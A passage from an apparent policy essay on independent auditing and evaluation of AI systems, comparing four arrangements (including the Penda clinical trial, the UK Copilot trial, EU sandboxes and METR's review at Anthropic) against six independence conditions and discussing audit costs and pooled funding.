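Brundage and colleagues go further than AEF-1. They want lead auditors with no direct shares in the company they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body that can remove an auditor's accreditation. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that would gain from a larger market for audits, including AVERI. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence on different ways of paying auditors is limited, and they don't recommend one. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the six companies in the White House accord will choose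 their own auditors.

Governments are starting to act too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. From January 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Under the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's discretion.

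### Four cases against the six conditions

The table applies the conditions to four arrangements. The EU column describes what the law requires, since few sandboxes have results to judge.

| Condition | Penda trial (PATH) | UK cross-government Copilot trial | EU AI sandbox | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest outcome, fixed in advance | Met: registered treatment failure as its primary outcome | Not met: relied on users' estimates of minutes saved | Partly: firm and regulator agree a plan, but the law requires no primary outcome | Partly: METR chose its methods, but Anthropic dropped a planned check |
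| Independent choice of sites and comparison | Partly: assigned clinicians at random, but only in the network that developed the tool | Not met: had no comparison group | Not met: firms apply for places, and the law requires no comparison group | Partly: compared progress with earlier years and other developers, but studied one company closely |
| Money without a stake, gifts disclosed | Mostly: the Gates Foundation paid, and the paper disclosed OpenAI's credits | Partly: a public body ran the study, but it was promoting AI | Partly: a public regulator supervises, but the firm has a stake in the test | Mostly: METR took no payment and disclosed its free tokens |
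| Raw data | Mostly: outside statisticians did the analysis, but Penda staff helped prepare the data | Partly: evaluators had survey answers and usage records, but no measure of finished work | Partly: the regulator supervises the test, but the Commission needs the firm's consent to read the exit report | Partly: METR saw extensive records, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Right to publish | Met: neither OpenAI nor the foundation had a say | Met: the government published the full report | Not met: the exit report needs the firm's consent | Partly: METR published its verdict, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
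| Stopping rule, separate buyer, competition | Partly: a safety board could recommend stopping, but OpenAI and the foundation announced a larger programme before the results | Partly: departments made their own purchases, but few set out in public what would make them stop | Partly: the regulator can suspend a risky test, but the exit report counts in the firm's favour | Not met: METR has no power over what Anthropic releases |

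The Kenyan trial meets these conditions best, and its main weakness lies in the events surrounding the research. The Copilot trial shows that the right to publish achieves little when a study has no comparison group. No arrangement fully meets the last condition, perhaps because evaluators can negotiate over data and publication but rarely influence what a buyer does next.

Some cells matter more than others. A sandbox exists partly to help firms comply with the law, so the missing comparison group is a fault only if somebody uses the exit report as evidence that a product works. In METR's case, the redactions matter more than the free tokens because the redactions limit what readers can check.

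### What strict terms cost

A company that dislikes these conditions can refuse to take part, and the public then learns nothing. The risk of refusal is sometimes exaggerated. The four companies in METR's pilot joined voluntarily, and METR reported that they had given it more direct access and more editorial independence than it had in earlier engagements. But METR also made concessions over redactions and withdrawal, and might have had no report to publish if it had insisted on every condition.

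Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A large buyer can similarly announce that it will count a refusal against a bidder, and Estonia could probably have done this. A small charity lacks this power and may have to choose which terms to insist on. It would do better to concede some of the supporting evidence than the right to publish its conclusion, since readers of a published report can at least see that evidence is missing.

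Strict terms can also delay a useful product, and cost more than the product does. Suppose the city expects to spend £100,000 a year on its chatbot for three years and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is worse than the telephone line. A trial that reliably detected this would save, on average:

0.4 × £300,000 = £120,000

A trial costing £60,000 would therefore be worth the money even before counting the harm to tenants. But if a charity pays £3,000 a year for a program to transcribe its meetings, and the charity can cancel at any time, a perfect trial would save at most £1,200 a year at the same 40% risk, so the charity should just try the program.

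For cheap, reversible uses that can do little harm, three terms are enough: the charity may publish its findings, it must disclose anything it got free, and the arrangement ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. These terms fit on a page and don't require a statistician. They would not suit a product that advises on medicines or decides who gets help with rent, however low its price.

Some trials cost much more than a charity can afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Testing a housing chatbot would presumably cost far less, but even a tenth of the lower figure is a large sum for a tenants' group. Standard agreements would reduce legal fees, and several charities could share one evaluator.

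### Depending on someone else

A pooled fund could pay for trials without letting each company choose its own examiner. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund financed by the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the first money. Philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap so far, but it is unpredictable and insufficient, according to the proposal.

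If six companies contributed equally to such a fund, each would provide about 17% of the money, above the 15% benchmark for dependence on a single client. Seven equal contributors would bring each share below 15%, and more than ten would bring it below 10%. The people running a fund started by the companies' own association could also come to prefer evaluators whom the companies like. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", which deals with this favouritism and makes dependence on a single company less serious. If an independent board appoints the evaluators, a company that withdraws its money takes it from the whole fund and not just from the evaluator who criticised it.

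Avoiding company money may replace one dependence with another. The Gates Foundation gave the Kenyan researchers independence from OpenAI, and then became OpenAI's partner in Horizon 1000. American government testers don't need company fees, but they answer to the White House. METR cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its funding comes from many donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors makes METR less vulnerable to the loss of any one, but donors who worry about the same risks may all hope for the same kind of finding.

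A rule against company vetoes should therefore apply to every other party. In the city's agreement, the mayor, the housing office, the tenants' charity and any foundation that helped to pay should give up the right to delay or change the report.
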